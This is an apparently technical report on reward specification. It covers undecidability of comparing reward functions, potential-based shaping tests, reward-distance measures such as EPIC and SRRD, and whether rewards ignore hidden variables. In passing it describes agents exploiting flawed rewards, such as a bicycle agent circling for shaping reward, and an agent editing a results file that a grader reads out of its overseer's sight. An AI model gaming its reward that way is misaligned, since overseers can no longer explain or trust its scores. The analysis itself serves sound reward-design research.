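For programs that always halt, the simulation template has already ruled out an algorithm that compares optimal policies. The comparison is undecidable even when the agent acts only once. Suppose the agent reads a prompt of any length and answers "A" or "B":

```
def reward(prompt, answer):
    best = "B" if halts_within(M, w, len(prompt)) else "A"
    return 1 if answer == best else 0
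```

The second reward function always gives 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". If M never halts on w, both reward functions have the same best answer to every prompt. If M halts on w, their best answers differ for all prompts that are long enough. When two reward functions make different policies optimal, a designer can still confirm this by trying prompts until the best answers differ, so the question is Π1.

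Comparisons are harder when rewards can arrive at any later time. Suppose the agent starts with a whole number s and chooses "stop" or "go". "Stop" ends the task with a reward of 0. "Go" leads to an endless chain of steps without further choices. Let e be a program that may run forever on some inputs, and consider two rewards with γ below 1:

- The first pays 1 at step t of the chain if e halts on s after exactly t steps, and 0 at all other steps.
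- The second pays 1 at the first step of the chain and 0 afterwards.

Like the simulation template, the program for the first reward always halts. If e halts on s, "go" has a positive return under the first reward and is the only optimal choice. If e never halts on s, both choices have a return of 0, so both are optimal. Under the second reward, "go" is the only optimal choice for every s. The two rewards therefore make the same policies optimal for every starting number if and only if e halts on every input.

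Whether a program halts on every input is a Π2-complete question. It is Π2 because the question is whether, for every input, there is a step at which the program halts. Any other Π2 question, "for every x, is there a y such that …?", reduces to it through a program that takes x as input and searches for such a y. Comparing optimal policies is therefore at least as hard as any Π2 question, so no algorithm can confirm every yes answer or every no answer.

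The comparison is no harder than that if the designer knows a bound on both rewards and the environment has finitely many actions and outcomes at each step, with known probabilities. The designer can then compute an action's value to any desired precision by cutting off the distant future. A finite calculation can therefore show that an action is worse than the best one, though there may be no finite calculation that shows a tie. The two rewards make the same policies optimal exactly when, for every calculation that shows an action to be suboptimal under one reward, there is a calculation that shows the same under the other. This condition has the Π2 form, so the comparison is Π2-complete. Both halves of this argument are derived here.

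The argument also works without infinitely many starting numbers. In the three-room building, s can be the number of steps the agent stays in H before its first move. Both reward functions give 10 for that move, which makes leaving H the best choice after any wait, because waiting another step would lose more reward than the later reward could add. In K, moving then counts as "go" and staying as "stop", and after that the agent's actions no longer affect its reward. The two reward functions make the same actions optimal after every history exactly when e halts on every input.

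The ranking of all policies is easier to compare than the set of optimal policies, although it contains more information. Suppose two bounded reward programs read histories in a finite environment with known probabilities, and each distinguishes between some policies. The coin-toss proof doesn't need the rewards to be tables, so if the rankings differ, the two programs order some pair of policies in opposite ways. Policies that follow a finite plan and then repeat one action come as close as necessary to that pair, so a search through them will eventually find a reversal and confirm that the rankings differ. No procedure can confirm every match, because the second program may return the same rewards as the first until M halts, and the negated rewards from then on.

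### Finite tables with hidden states

Finite reward tables are easy to compare when the agent can see which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, which several states may share, and must choose its actions based on the observations so far. Planning can then be undecidable even though the states, actions and reward table are finite.

In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) credit Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) with showing that no algorithm can decide whether the best expected return in a POMDP is greater than a given number c. This holds for discounted returns, undiscounted totals and long-run averages. For undiscounted totals and long-run averages, Latha and colleagues prove that "greater than c" and "at least c" are both undecidable, even if the agent always receives the same observation.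 Their theorem covers the expected value and three measures that account for risk. For discounted returns, they prove that no algorithm can decide whether the best possible average over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5% of runs, is greater than 0.

When the number of steps is fixed, an algorithm can decide all these questions. An algorithm can also approximate the best discounted return to any precision. If that return is greater than c, a close enough approximation will confirm it, but if the two are equal, the algorithm may never settle the question. No one yet knows whether an algorithm can decide if the expected discounted return is at least c.

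All of these questions concern the best return under one reward, so comparing two rewards takes a further argument. For undiscounted totals, that argument can be built on the proof by Latha and colleagues. They translate a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, into a POMDP with a target state. If the machine halts, some policy reaches the target with probability above b; otherwise, no policy reaches it with probability above a, where a is less than b.

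Suppose the agent may quit at an added first step, and let c be a number between a and b. Both rewards give 1 for reaching the target, but the first gives c for quitting and the second gives 2. Under the second reward, quitting is always the only optimal choice. Under the first, it is the only optimal choice if the machine runs forever, and it isn't optimal if the machine halts. So no algorithm can decide whether two finite reward tables make the same policies optimal in a POMDP with undiscounted totals. This step is this report's own derivation, and it relies on the gap between a and b. The discounted result for expected returns provides no such gap, so the argument leaves the discounted comparison open.

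Comparing how two reward tables rank all policies is again easier. For discounted rewards, an algorithm can decide whether two tables rank all policies of a POMDP identically, by an argument also derived here. The agent's belief is the list of probabilities it assigns to the states. Let π be the policy that always takes one particular action, and let c be the expected gain from taking another action once before following π. For each action, c is a linear function of the belief, so its values at a finite set of reachable beliefs, with no more of them than there are states, determine its values at all other reachable beliefs. As with ordinary tables, the rankings are identical if and only if one table's list of c values is a positive multiple of the other's, or both lists contain only zeros.

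## Is an added reward term potential-based shaping?

An extra reward F for partial progress can speed up learning, but the agent may collect it repeatedly instead of doing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent on a bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

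Potential-based shaping prevents this by taking the reward back when the agent loses its progress. For a potential Φ, the added term is

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a potential-based term never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

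### How the terms cancel

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total of F is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the run goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't choose where it starts, so F changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

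In the three-room building, let Φ be 0 in H, 5 in K and 10 in O, with γ = 0.9. Moving from H to K adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, moving from K to O adds 4, and moving from O back to H subtracts 10. The discounted total for a full lap from H is 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0.

Klassen also gives the proof for single actions. Shaping lowers the expected return after every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Shaping lowers every policy's returns in this way, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

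An ideal potential would be the best expected return from each state, which for the coffee reward is 3.32 in H, 3.69 in K and 2.99 in O. Every move then has a shaped reward of exactly 0, while staying has a shaped reward of -0.33 in H, -0.37 in K and -0.30 in O. The agent can recognise a wasted step immediately instead of waiting for a delivery. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen's example is a grid world where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and its potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

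Two potentials that differ by a constant make the same policies optimal but may not help learning equally. Adding 50 to every potential in the building lowers every reward by 5, so shaping now subtracts 0.5 from the reward for the step from H to K instead of adding 4.5. An agent whose initial estimates are all 0 would at first treat this useful step as a bad one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on these initial estimates and on the original rewards, and they derive shifts of the potential that increase the benefit.

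The cancellation can fail when runs end. Suppose the run ends when the agent enters O, and the original reward is 0.5 for each step it stays in H. Staying forever has a return of 5, and walking to O has a return of 0. With the potentials above, shaping adds 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.1 to the return from walking to O, so the agent now prefers to leave. The designer can fix this by setting the potential to 0 wherever a run ends. The last step then adds 0.9 × −5 = −4.5 to the return, which cancels the 4.5 from the first step.

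### When a harmless term must be shaping

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, call a reward conservative if all infinite runs from the same state have the same discounted total. The name comes from physics, where the work done by a conservative force depends only on a path's endpoints. For bounded rewards and γ below 1, they prove that a reward is conservative if and only if it has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some bounded Φ.

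We have seen that bounded shaping is conservative. For the converse, suppose F is conservative, so all runs from s have the same total of F, and let Φ(s) be minus that total. A run that starts with the step from s to s' has the total F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'), which must equal −Φ(s). Rearranging gives the shaping formula, F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This also explains the converse by Ng and colleagues. Suppose adding F never changes the optimal policies, whatever the original reward is. If the original reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. This means all policies have the same expected return under F. In a deterministic environment such as the building, F is therefore conservative, which makes it potential-based shaping.

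Random environments need an extra condition. Ng and colleagues assumed that the designer knows nothing about which steps are possible. Jenner and colleagues show that a weaker condition called distinguishing actions is enough, meaning that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions, one for each. If this condition holds and the designer knows where the walls are but not how reliably the agent moves, bounded shaping is still the only kind of term that is safe to add for every original reward and every level of reliability.

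The converse can fail without this condition. Suppose each run starts in a lift that stops at K or O at random, and the agent can't return to the lift. A bonus of 1 for stopping at O can't change the optimal policies, since the agent can't affect where the lift stops. But the bonus isn't potential-based shaping. Staying in K or O adds no bonus, so both potentials must be 0, and then stopping at K would have to give the same bonus as stopping at O.

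A term that isn't shaping can also be harmless for one particular reward. The penalty of 1 for staying in K, which turned R1 into R3 in the previous section, isn't shaping, yet always moving remained the only optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A designer whose reward and environment are fixed can compare the optimal policies directly instead of testing for shaping. The shaping test is more useful when the original reward or the environment may still change.

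### The test for tables

To test whether a table F is potential-based shaping, the designer writes the equation γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') for every possible step. These linear equations have one unknown, Φ(s), for each state, and elimination with exact fractions decides whether they have a solution. For the building, there are six equations and three unknowns.

The test is shorter if the agent can stay in a state. Staying adds γΦ(s) − Φ(s), so the potential must be

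Φ(s) = −F(s, a, s) / (1 − γ),

and the designer only has to check the remaining steps. The table applies this to the term above and to a common mistake, which is to reward the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) and forget γ.

| Step | Correct term | γ omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in H | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in K | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in O | −1 | 0 |
| H to K | 4.5 | 5 |
| K to O | 4 | 5 |
| O to H | −10 | −10 |

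In the middle column, the first three rows give the potentials 0, 5 and 10, and the last three rows are consistent with them. In the right column, the potential would have to be 0 in every room, so every move would have to add 0. The moves add 5, 5 and −10, so the term isn't potential-based shaping. A lap from H adds 5 + 4.5 − 8.1 = 1.4 instead of 0.

With the mistaken term, an agent with the coffee reward makes one delivery and then stays in the office forever. Leaving O gives −10 and the next lap adds only 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 6 = 9.36, including the reward for the coffee, while staying gives 0. The correct term gives −1 for every step spent in O, so the agent can't avoid losing its 10 points of potential by waiting.

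Jenner and colleagues also give a test that doesn't require finding Φ, which compares two-step routes with the same start and end. If F is potential-based shaping, waiting in H and then moving to K must add as much as moving first and then waiting in K. For the correct term, both orders add 4.05. If the designer omits γ, waiting first adds 4.5 and moving first adds 5. In the building, it is enough to compare the two orders from each of the three rooms. In general, comparing two-step routes is enough if rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, and any two steps out of the same state can continue to a common state.

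When γ is below 1, any rewards around a single cycle fit some potential, so testing one cycle alone cannot expose a mistake. If the agent could only move and never stay, for example, the mistaken term would pass the test with potentials of about −5.17, −0.18 and 5.35. The term would do no harm in that case, because the agent would have no choices to distort. But if the agent can also stay, a designer who tests F only on records of it moving will miss the mistake. If γ = 1, the correct formula is the plain difference in potentials, and the rewards around every cycle must add up to 0.

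### Potentials that use memory

For a reward machine, the potential can depend on the pair of room and internal state. Suppose the designer of the single-delivery machine wants to encourage the agent to fetch its first coffee, and gives (K, u1) a potential of 5 and every other pair a potential of 0. The first step from H to K then adds 4.5, staying in K before the delivery subtracts 0.5, and the delivery step subtracts 5. After the delivery, all steps add 0. No potential on the rooms alone can do this, because the step from H to K adds 4.5 the first time and 0 after the delivery. On the product, the test has ten equations and five unknowns, with one unknown for each reachable pair.

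Klassen describes a similar experiment by Ng and colleagues, in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They expanded the state to record the flags collected so far, and the potential estimated the remaining time from the number of flags still missing.

Rewards for beating an earlier record are often not potential-based shaping, though they look like it. For example, *COBALT*'s progress term is 0.1 times the difference between the current share of passed tests and the best earlier share. Suppose the best share is 0.5 and there are two attempts left, without discounting. A model that fails every test and then passes them all receives −0.05 + 0.05 = 0. A model that passes them all twice receives 0.05 + 0 = 0.05. Both end with the same best share and the same latest share, so no potential function of those two numbers can produce this term. Rewarding the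 increase in the best share would be shaping, and would not penalise a failed attempt.

### Why the potential must be bounded

In an infinite environment, a term can have the potential-based form and still change the optimal policy. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with states numbered by the integers. The agent starts at 0, goes either left or right, and can then only continue outwards. Suppose F is 1 for the first step to the right and 0 for every other step, which favours going right. F fits the formula if Φ is 0 at the start and everywhere to the left, and (1/γ)ⁿ at position n to the right. The first step to the right adds γ × (1/γ) − 0 = 1, and every later step adds 0. On this path, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) equals 1 from the first step onwards, because the potential grows exactly as fast as the discount shrinks it.

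The same thing happens whenever the potential may depend on the entire history. Two different histories never lead to the same longer history, so the designer can start with a potential of 0 and work out each later one from the one before it:

Φ(new history) = (F + Φ(old history)) / γ.

This works for any F, so every added reward term has the form of potential-based shaping if the potential can be unbounded and depend on the whole history. The question is informative only if the potential must be bounded or can depend only on part of the history, such as the current room. The earlier simulation template used potentials on rooms.

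### Reward programs

The simulation template has already shown that no algorithm can confirm every shaping term. This is true even if the state is a single whole number. Suppose the state is a counter, and each of two actions, 0 and 1, either leaves the counter unchanged or raises it by 1, at random. Consider this term:

```
def F(s, action, next_s):
    return action if halts_within(M, w, s) else 0
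```

If M never halts on w, F is always 0, which is shaping with Φ = 0. If M halts after t steps, then a step that leaves the counter at t adds 0 after action 0 and 1 after action 1. Shaping can't depend on the action, so F isn't shaping. Therefore F is shaping if and only if M never halts on w.

An algorithm can confirm every case in which a term isn't shaping, so the question is Π1. When the agent can stay in every state, F is shaping in form exactly if

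F(s, a, s') = (F(s, b, s) − γF(s', b', s')) / (1 − γ)

for every possible step from s to s' and all actions b and b' that can leave the agent in s and in s'. A search through all the steps will eventually find a violation if there is one. The search also works when the agent can't always stay, although it has to look for a finite set of equations that contradict each other. If no potential satisfies all the equations, such a set always exists.

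Requiring a bounded potential makes the question harder. Let c(s) be the count of halting inputs at step s, as defined in the boundedness section, and let F = γc(s') − c(s). F is always potential-based, and the steps that leave the counter unchanged force the potential to be c, so the potential is bounded if and only if M halts on finitely many inputs. The general question is whether there is a bound B such that, for every step, the equation holds and the potentials lie between −B and B. This has the Σ2 form, so together with the reduction it is Σ2-complete, just like the question of whether a reward is bounded. Both reductions are derived here.

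The extra difficulty disappears if the designer knows a bound on F and the agent can stay in every state. The potential is then at most that bound divided by 1 − γ, and only the Π1 question remains. An unbounded potential can also be harmless. In the last example, c grows by at most about 1 per step on average, which is too slow to outweigh the discount, so the leftover term γ^T c(s_T) still approaches 0 and the optimal policies don't change. The designer needs this term to vanish, and a bound is a convenient way to guarantee that.

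Building a shaping term is usually easier than recognising one. The designer, or a language model, writes only Φ, and the surrounding software passes it one state at a time and computes γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The result is potential-based as long as the code for Φ halts and always returns the same number for the same state. If Φ needs to change over time, the software can instead compute γΦ(s', t + 1) − Φ(s, t), whose terms cancel in the same way.

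To guarantee a bound on F, the software should clip Φ before taking the difference, because clipping F afterwards can destroy the potential-based form. In the building example, clipping the correct term to between −1 and 1 changes the values for the three moves to 1, 1 and −1, so a lap from H adds 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09 instead of 0.

### Removing shaping before comparing rewards

Someone who receives two finished reward functions may want to know whether they differ only by shaping. One approach is to convert each to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping, and compare the results. STARC, from the previous section, does this with the returns of a chosen policy. EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, uses only averages of the reward:

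C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here S and S' are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of s', the first term on the right rises and the average of γR(s', A, S') falls by the same amount. The other potentials cancel too. EPIC then measures the correlation between the two canonical rewards, so their scale doesn't affect the result. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one.

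The canonical form of a pure shaping term is 0 everywhere, but only if the table also contains the right values for impossible steps. Suppose the designer enters the correct shaping values for the building's six possible steps and 0 for the other twelve. With uniform averages, the canonical value for moving from H to K is then 4.425 instead of 0. Gleave and colleagues include impossible steps on purpose, because those steps may become possible in another environment, but for a fixed building the values of those steps are arbitrary.

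Jenner and colleagues propose a canonical form that uses only possible steps. It is the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from R by shaping, and the designer can find it by solving linear equations. They call it divergence-free because, in each state, the rewards on outgoing steps add up to γ times the sum of the rewards on incoming steps. For the correct term in the building, this form is 0. For the term without γ, it is about −0.51 for staying in H, 0.53 for staying in O, and within 0.04 of 0 for the other steps. From these values, the designer can also see that the mistake favours waiting in the office over waiting in the hall.

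In large environments, designers have to estimate canonical forms from sampled steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* how missing samples affect EPIC. They took eight states with a constant reward, added random shaping 1,000 times, and estimated the canonical value of one step each time. When the sample included every step, shaping had no effect, so the standard deviation of the estimates was 0. It rose to 2.84 with about 33% of the steps missing and to 7.36 with about 77% missing.

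Their alternative, SRRD, adds four averages and takes them over states that follow one another in the sample. They tested it in seven domains with four kinds of reward by having a classifier identify which agent a reward came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases, and more accurate than DARD, an earlier refinement of EPIC, in 24. With handwritten rewards in a grid world, for example, its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 69.3% for EPIC. They also prove that SRRD's upper limit on the error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's, assuming the sample contains nearly all the steps that follow the environment's normal course. That limit still grows with the size of the potential, so it doesn't guarantee a small error.

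Even an accurate estimate covers only the steps in the sample. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the real goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on steps from a random policy and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, so they looked almost equivalent. But an agent trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only when the sample came from a mixture of both policies, which often got round a wall and then strayed from the goal.

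A positive distance doesn't prove that two rewards differ by more than shaping either, since it may come from missing samples. But if the linear equations for the sampled steps have no solution in exact arithmetic, the difference between the rewards is certainly not shaping. When positions are continuous, though, a sampled run may never visit the same state twice, and then the equations always have a solution, whatever the rewards are.

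A designer who can run the code on any pair of states doesn't have to rely on recorded runs. The designer can choose two states, evaluate the difference between the rewards for staying in each and for going from one to the other, and check the formula from the previous subsection. The term that omits γ fails this check on the first pair of states with different potentials. A term that changes only after M halts passes the check on every pair the designer tries before then.

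## Does the reward depend only on what is observed?

A potential may use anything in the state, including things the agent can't see. Suppose the three-room building has a light that is hidden from the agent, and consider four ways to reward the step from K to O:

| | Ignores the past | Uses the past |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the light | Pays for every delivery | Pays for the first delivery |
| Uses the light | Pays for every delivery with the light on | Pays for the first delivery with the light on |

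The top-left reward is the only one that depends on just the current rooms and action. The designer therefore has to check separately whether the reward ignores hidden variables and whether it ignores the past.

Typical hidden variables are files, clocks, random seeds and the internal values of a simulator. If the light is on at random half the time, a delivery that gets a reward of 1 only when the light is on gets 0.5 on average, and the agent can't change that. A variable that the agent can change but its overseer can't see is more dangerous. For example, if a grader reads a results file that the agent can edit, an overseer who sees only the final answers can't explain the score. But some hidden variables should affect the reward, such as a reference answer that the grader needs to check a response but the model doesn't see. So the designer has to list the variables that shouldn't affect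 the reward.

Let o be everything visible in the current step, a the action, and h the hidden value. The reward ignores h if

R(o, h, a) = R(o, h', a)

for every o and a and every two hidden values h and h'. To ask whether the reward ignores the past, the designer uses the same equation with the earlier steps in place of h.

### Why one run is not enough

If a delivery with the light on gets a reward of 1, the designer can't infer from that what the reward would have been with the light off. The equation relates two runs, so checking one run at a time can't establish it.

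Computer security has the same problem with secrets. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. That is, deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves the output to every user in the second group unchanged. For example, if a file didn't exist at the start, and the commands that create, change or delete it don't interfere with some user, the system always reports to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever the others have done. For a reward, the commands to delete are whatever changes the hidden variable, and the output is the reward. The definition allows infinitely many states, so it covers programs as well as finite machines.

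*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contrasts noninterference with rules such as "never write to the network after reading a file". A single run can break such a rule, but whether a run is acceptable under noninterference depends on which other runs the system has. The paper calls requirements on the whole set of runs hyperproperties. Ignoring h is a simple hyperproperty, because two finite runs are enough to refute it.

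One can turn such a requirement into an ordinary one by running two copies of the system side by side, a method called self-composition. For a reward program, it looks like this:

```
def differs(o, a, h1, h2):
    return 1 if reward(o, h1, a) != reward(o, h2, a) else 0
```

If the reward program always halts, it ignores h exactly when `differs` never returns 1. So a tool that can prove that a program never returns 1 can also prove that such a reward ignores h. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties and uses existing tools to check high-level industrial designs.

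When rewards are random, comparing only the sets of possible rewards can miss a leak of the hidden value. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but an implementation that always outputs the secret bit also fits this description. It is safer to make the random seed an explicit input and use the same seed in two runs that differ only in the hidden value. If the rewards are equal for every seed, the hidden value has no effect on the reward.

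### Finite tables

For a finite table, the designer groups the rows by observation and action and checks that all rows in each group have the same reward. With the light included, the building's table has 12 possible rows, two for each of the six possible steps. If the reward pays only for deliveries with the light on, the group "K, move, O" contains both a 1 and a 0.

The answer can change if the designer leaves out rows that never occur. Suppose a motion sensor keeps the light on exactly while the agent is in K, and the reward is 1 for moving while the light is on. This reward depends on the light in the full table, but the rows where the light is off in K or on elsewhere never occur in the building. Without those rows, the reward matches the coffee table. If the bulb fails, the two rewards differ again.

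An agent can sometimes work out a hidden variable from its past. Suppose the agent sees only the room, has a third action, "take", that picks up a cup, and earns 1 for reaching O from K with a cup. The reward depends on whether the agent has a cup, which it can't see, but an agent that remembers taking a cup knows that it has one.

To test whether the visible history determines the reward, the designer can search pairs of states:

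1. Start with all pairs of possible starting states that look the same to the agent, including each state paired with itself.
2. Apply the same action to both states in a pair, and keep every pair of next states that also look the same.
3. Continue until there are no new pairs. If the two steps from a pair look the same but pay differently, the visible history doesn't determine the reward.

With |S| states there are at most |S|² pairs, so the search always ends. If "take" always works and the agent starts without a cup, the search never finds a pair in which only one state has a cup. If "take" fails half the time and the observations don't show it, the search finds such a pair in K, and moving to O then gives a reward of 1 from one state and 0 from the other.

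Some forms of noninterference are undecidable even for finite-state systems. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) proves this for two definitions that apply when information may pass between two parties only through a third. The proof needs only one fixed policy with four parties. The equation for rewards has no intermediaries, so this result doesn't affect it.

### Minimising a reward machine

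In a reward machine, the internal state is the only record of the past. Minimising the machine shows the designer how much of this memory the rewards depend on. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes reward machines as an application of Mealy machines, which are finite-state machines with an output on each transition, so the standard minimisation method applies. The designer removes the internal states that no sequence of labels can reach, then groups the rest by their rewards and splits the groups in rounds, as in the comparison of two machines.

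Each final group becomes one state of the smallest machine that gives the same rewards on every label sequence. If there is only one group, the reward depends only on the current label.

The repeating machine needs both its states, because "entered O" gives reward 0 in u0 and 1 in u1. For the single-delivery machine, the first round groups u0 and u2 together, because both give reward 0 for every possible next label. The second round separates them, because "entered K" leads from u0 to u1 but from u2 back to u2. The machine therefore needs all three states.

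Minimisation preserves the rewards for every sequence of labels, including sequences that can't occur in the building. The repeating machine needs memory to produce its rewards across all these sequences. In the building, however, it gives the same rewards as the coffee table, and so would a machine with a single state that gives 1 for "entered O".

To answer this for a particular environment, the designer lists the reachable steps of the product, groups them by room, action and next room, and compares the rewards in each group. The repeating machine has six steps, each in its own group, so the reward never varies within a group. The single-delivery machine has ten steps. Its group "K, move, O" contains a reward of 1 from (K, u1) and a reward of 0 from (K, u2), so this machine needs memory even in the building.

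Adding doors to the building changes the answer for the repeating machine:

| Building | Does the current label determine the reward? | Do the current room and the next room determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
| With a door from H to O | No | Yes |
| With doors from H to O and from K to H | No | No |

With the first door, the agent can enter O without having been to K, so the reward for entering O is sometimes 0. The room the agent leaves and the room it enters still determine the reward, because only the step from K to O earns 1. With the second door as well, the agent can go from K to H and then to O. The two rooms no longer determine the reward, because the step from H to O earns 1 if the agent has been to K since it was last in O, and 0 otherwise. A designer who expects the building to change should therefore rely on the answer for the machine alone.

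In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) look for a machine that explains an agent's behaviour when the observer knows neither the rewards nor the labels. They define the smallest machine relative to one environment. If the agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories must lead to different internal states of the machine. An observer can therefore confirm, without seeing any rewards, that the reward depends on the past, provided the agent is optimal in their sense. Identical behaviour after different histories doesn't prove that the reward is independent of the past, as the earlier block-stacking example shows.

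### What the labels read

A machine with one internal state can still depend on a hidden variable through its labels. For example, it may give a reward of 1 for the label "entered O with the light on" when the light is hidden. The designer should also check the labelling function by grouping steps with the same observations and comparing their labels.

If the labels in a group differ, the reward may still ignore the hidden variable. Two labels are interchangeable if every state of the minimised machine gives the same reward and the same next state for both. The designer merges interchangeable labels and repeats the comparison.

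Sensor labels can also differ from the true ones. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), an agent in a ten-cell workspace gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without entering a cell with an obstacle. Faulty sensors report an obstacle in the coffee cell and a second office next to the real one. When the agent succeeds, the reward machine outputs 1 if it is given the true labels, but if it is given the sensed labels, it registers a collision in the coffee cell and never outputs 1.

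Verginis and colleagues conclude that no machine reading these sensed labels can give the true reward. For example, an agent that is allowed to wait could stay at the false office for a step or walk to the real one. Both runs have the same sensed labels, but only the second should be rewarded. Verginis and colleagues' learning algorithm instead keeps a probability for each label and updates it with new sensor readings. They prove that the algorithm eventually finds an equivalent reward machine if the label estimates become more likely right than wrong and the training runs are long enough.

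### Reward programs that always halt

The simulation template has already shown, with the hidden light, that no algorithm can confirm every case of independence. The same argument works for a language model that sees a prompt but not a secret bit:

```
def reward(prompt, answer, secret):
    if halts_within(M, w, len(prompt)):
        return secret
    return 0
```

This reward ignores the secret exactly when M never halts on w. If a reward does depend on the secret, anyone can confirm it by running the program twice on the same prompt and answer, with two values of the secret that give different rewards.

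If there were only finitely many prompts and answers, the designer could try every combination with both secrets. But this isn't enough if the hidden value can take infinitely many values. With a single prompt and a hidden whole number h, a program can return 1 if M halts within h steps and 0 otherwise.

The same holds for whether the reward depends on past steps. If two histories end in the same step but have different rewards, the reward depends on the past, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which it doesn't.

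Larger sets of histories can show how much memory a reward needs. Two histories need different internal states if adding the same labels to both leads to different rewards. If a designer finds k + 1 histories and can separate every pair this way, no machine with k internal states can replace the program. For the single-delivery reward, three such histories are the empty one, "entered K", and "entered K, entered O". Adding "entered O" separates the second from the other two, and adding "entered K, entered O" separates the first from the third, so no machine with two internal states can give this reward on all label sequences.

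It is harder to decide whether a finite machine of any size could replace a program. The boundedness section describes a program whose reward is the number of inputs on which M has halted so far. If this count stops growing, a finite machine can count the steps up to the last change and then repeat the final reward. If the count grows forever, the reward takes infinitely many values, so no finite machine can produce it. A finite machine can replace this program exactly when M halts on finitely many inputs. The general question of whether some finite machine agrees with a program on every history has the Σ2 form, so with this reduction it is Σ2-complete. The reduction is derived here.

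### Reward programs that may run forever

Without a guarantee that the code halts, an algorithm can't confirm every case of dependence either. Pérez-Acle proves this for programs that read one secret bit and publish a sequence of values. A program is confidential if its complete published sequence is the same for both values of the bit. The proof uses two programs, u and v, built from any M and w:

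| Program | If the secret is 0 | If the secret is 1 | M never halts on w | M halts on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | Runs M on w, then publishes 0 | Runs M on w, then publishes 1 | Confidential: both sequences are empty | Leaks: one publishes 0, the other 1 |
| v | Publishes 0 immediately | Runs M on w, then publishes 0 | Leaks: one publishes 0, the other nothing | Confidential: both publish 0 |

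No algorithm can confirm every case in which M never halts. An algorithm that confirmed every confidential program could do this by checking u, and one that confirmed every leak could do it by checking v, so neither algorithm can exist.

Program v shows why two runs are no longer enough to confirm a leak. When one run has published a 0 and the other nothing, the second may still publish the same 0.

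Any leak detector that accepts finite certificates and never flags a confidential program fails on some variant of v. Instead of simulating M, this variant searches for a certificate that it leaks, just as the program in the argument about unreachable maxima searches for a certificate about itself. The search never succeeds, so the program leaks and the detector does not flag it.

The theorem depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees the published values, their order and their number, but not their timing, and can't tell whether a silent run has stopped. A value that never appears still counts as a difference. Pérez-Acle calls this model termination-insensitive, but the usual definition of that term is more permissive. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) explains that the usual definition allows a program to leak information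 purely through whether it terminates.

*Sheaf semantics of termination-insensitive noninterference* (2022) states two definitions for programs with a single output, which is the closest case to a reward:

- **Termination-sensitive:** the program either returns the same output for every secret or runs forever for every secret.
- **Termination-insensitive:** any two secrets for which the program halts give the same output.

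*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) likewise treats termination as a separate condition, which requires the program to halt for both secrets or for neither.

If u and v return their values as rewards instead of publishing them, v satisfies the termination-insensitive definition whether or not M halts, because it can only return 0. Every leak is confirmable under this definition, because a leak consists of two halting runs with different rewards. Independence is still not confirmable, because u satisfies the definition exactly when M never halts.

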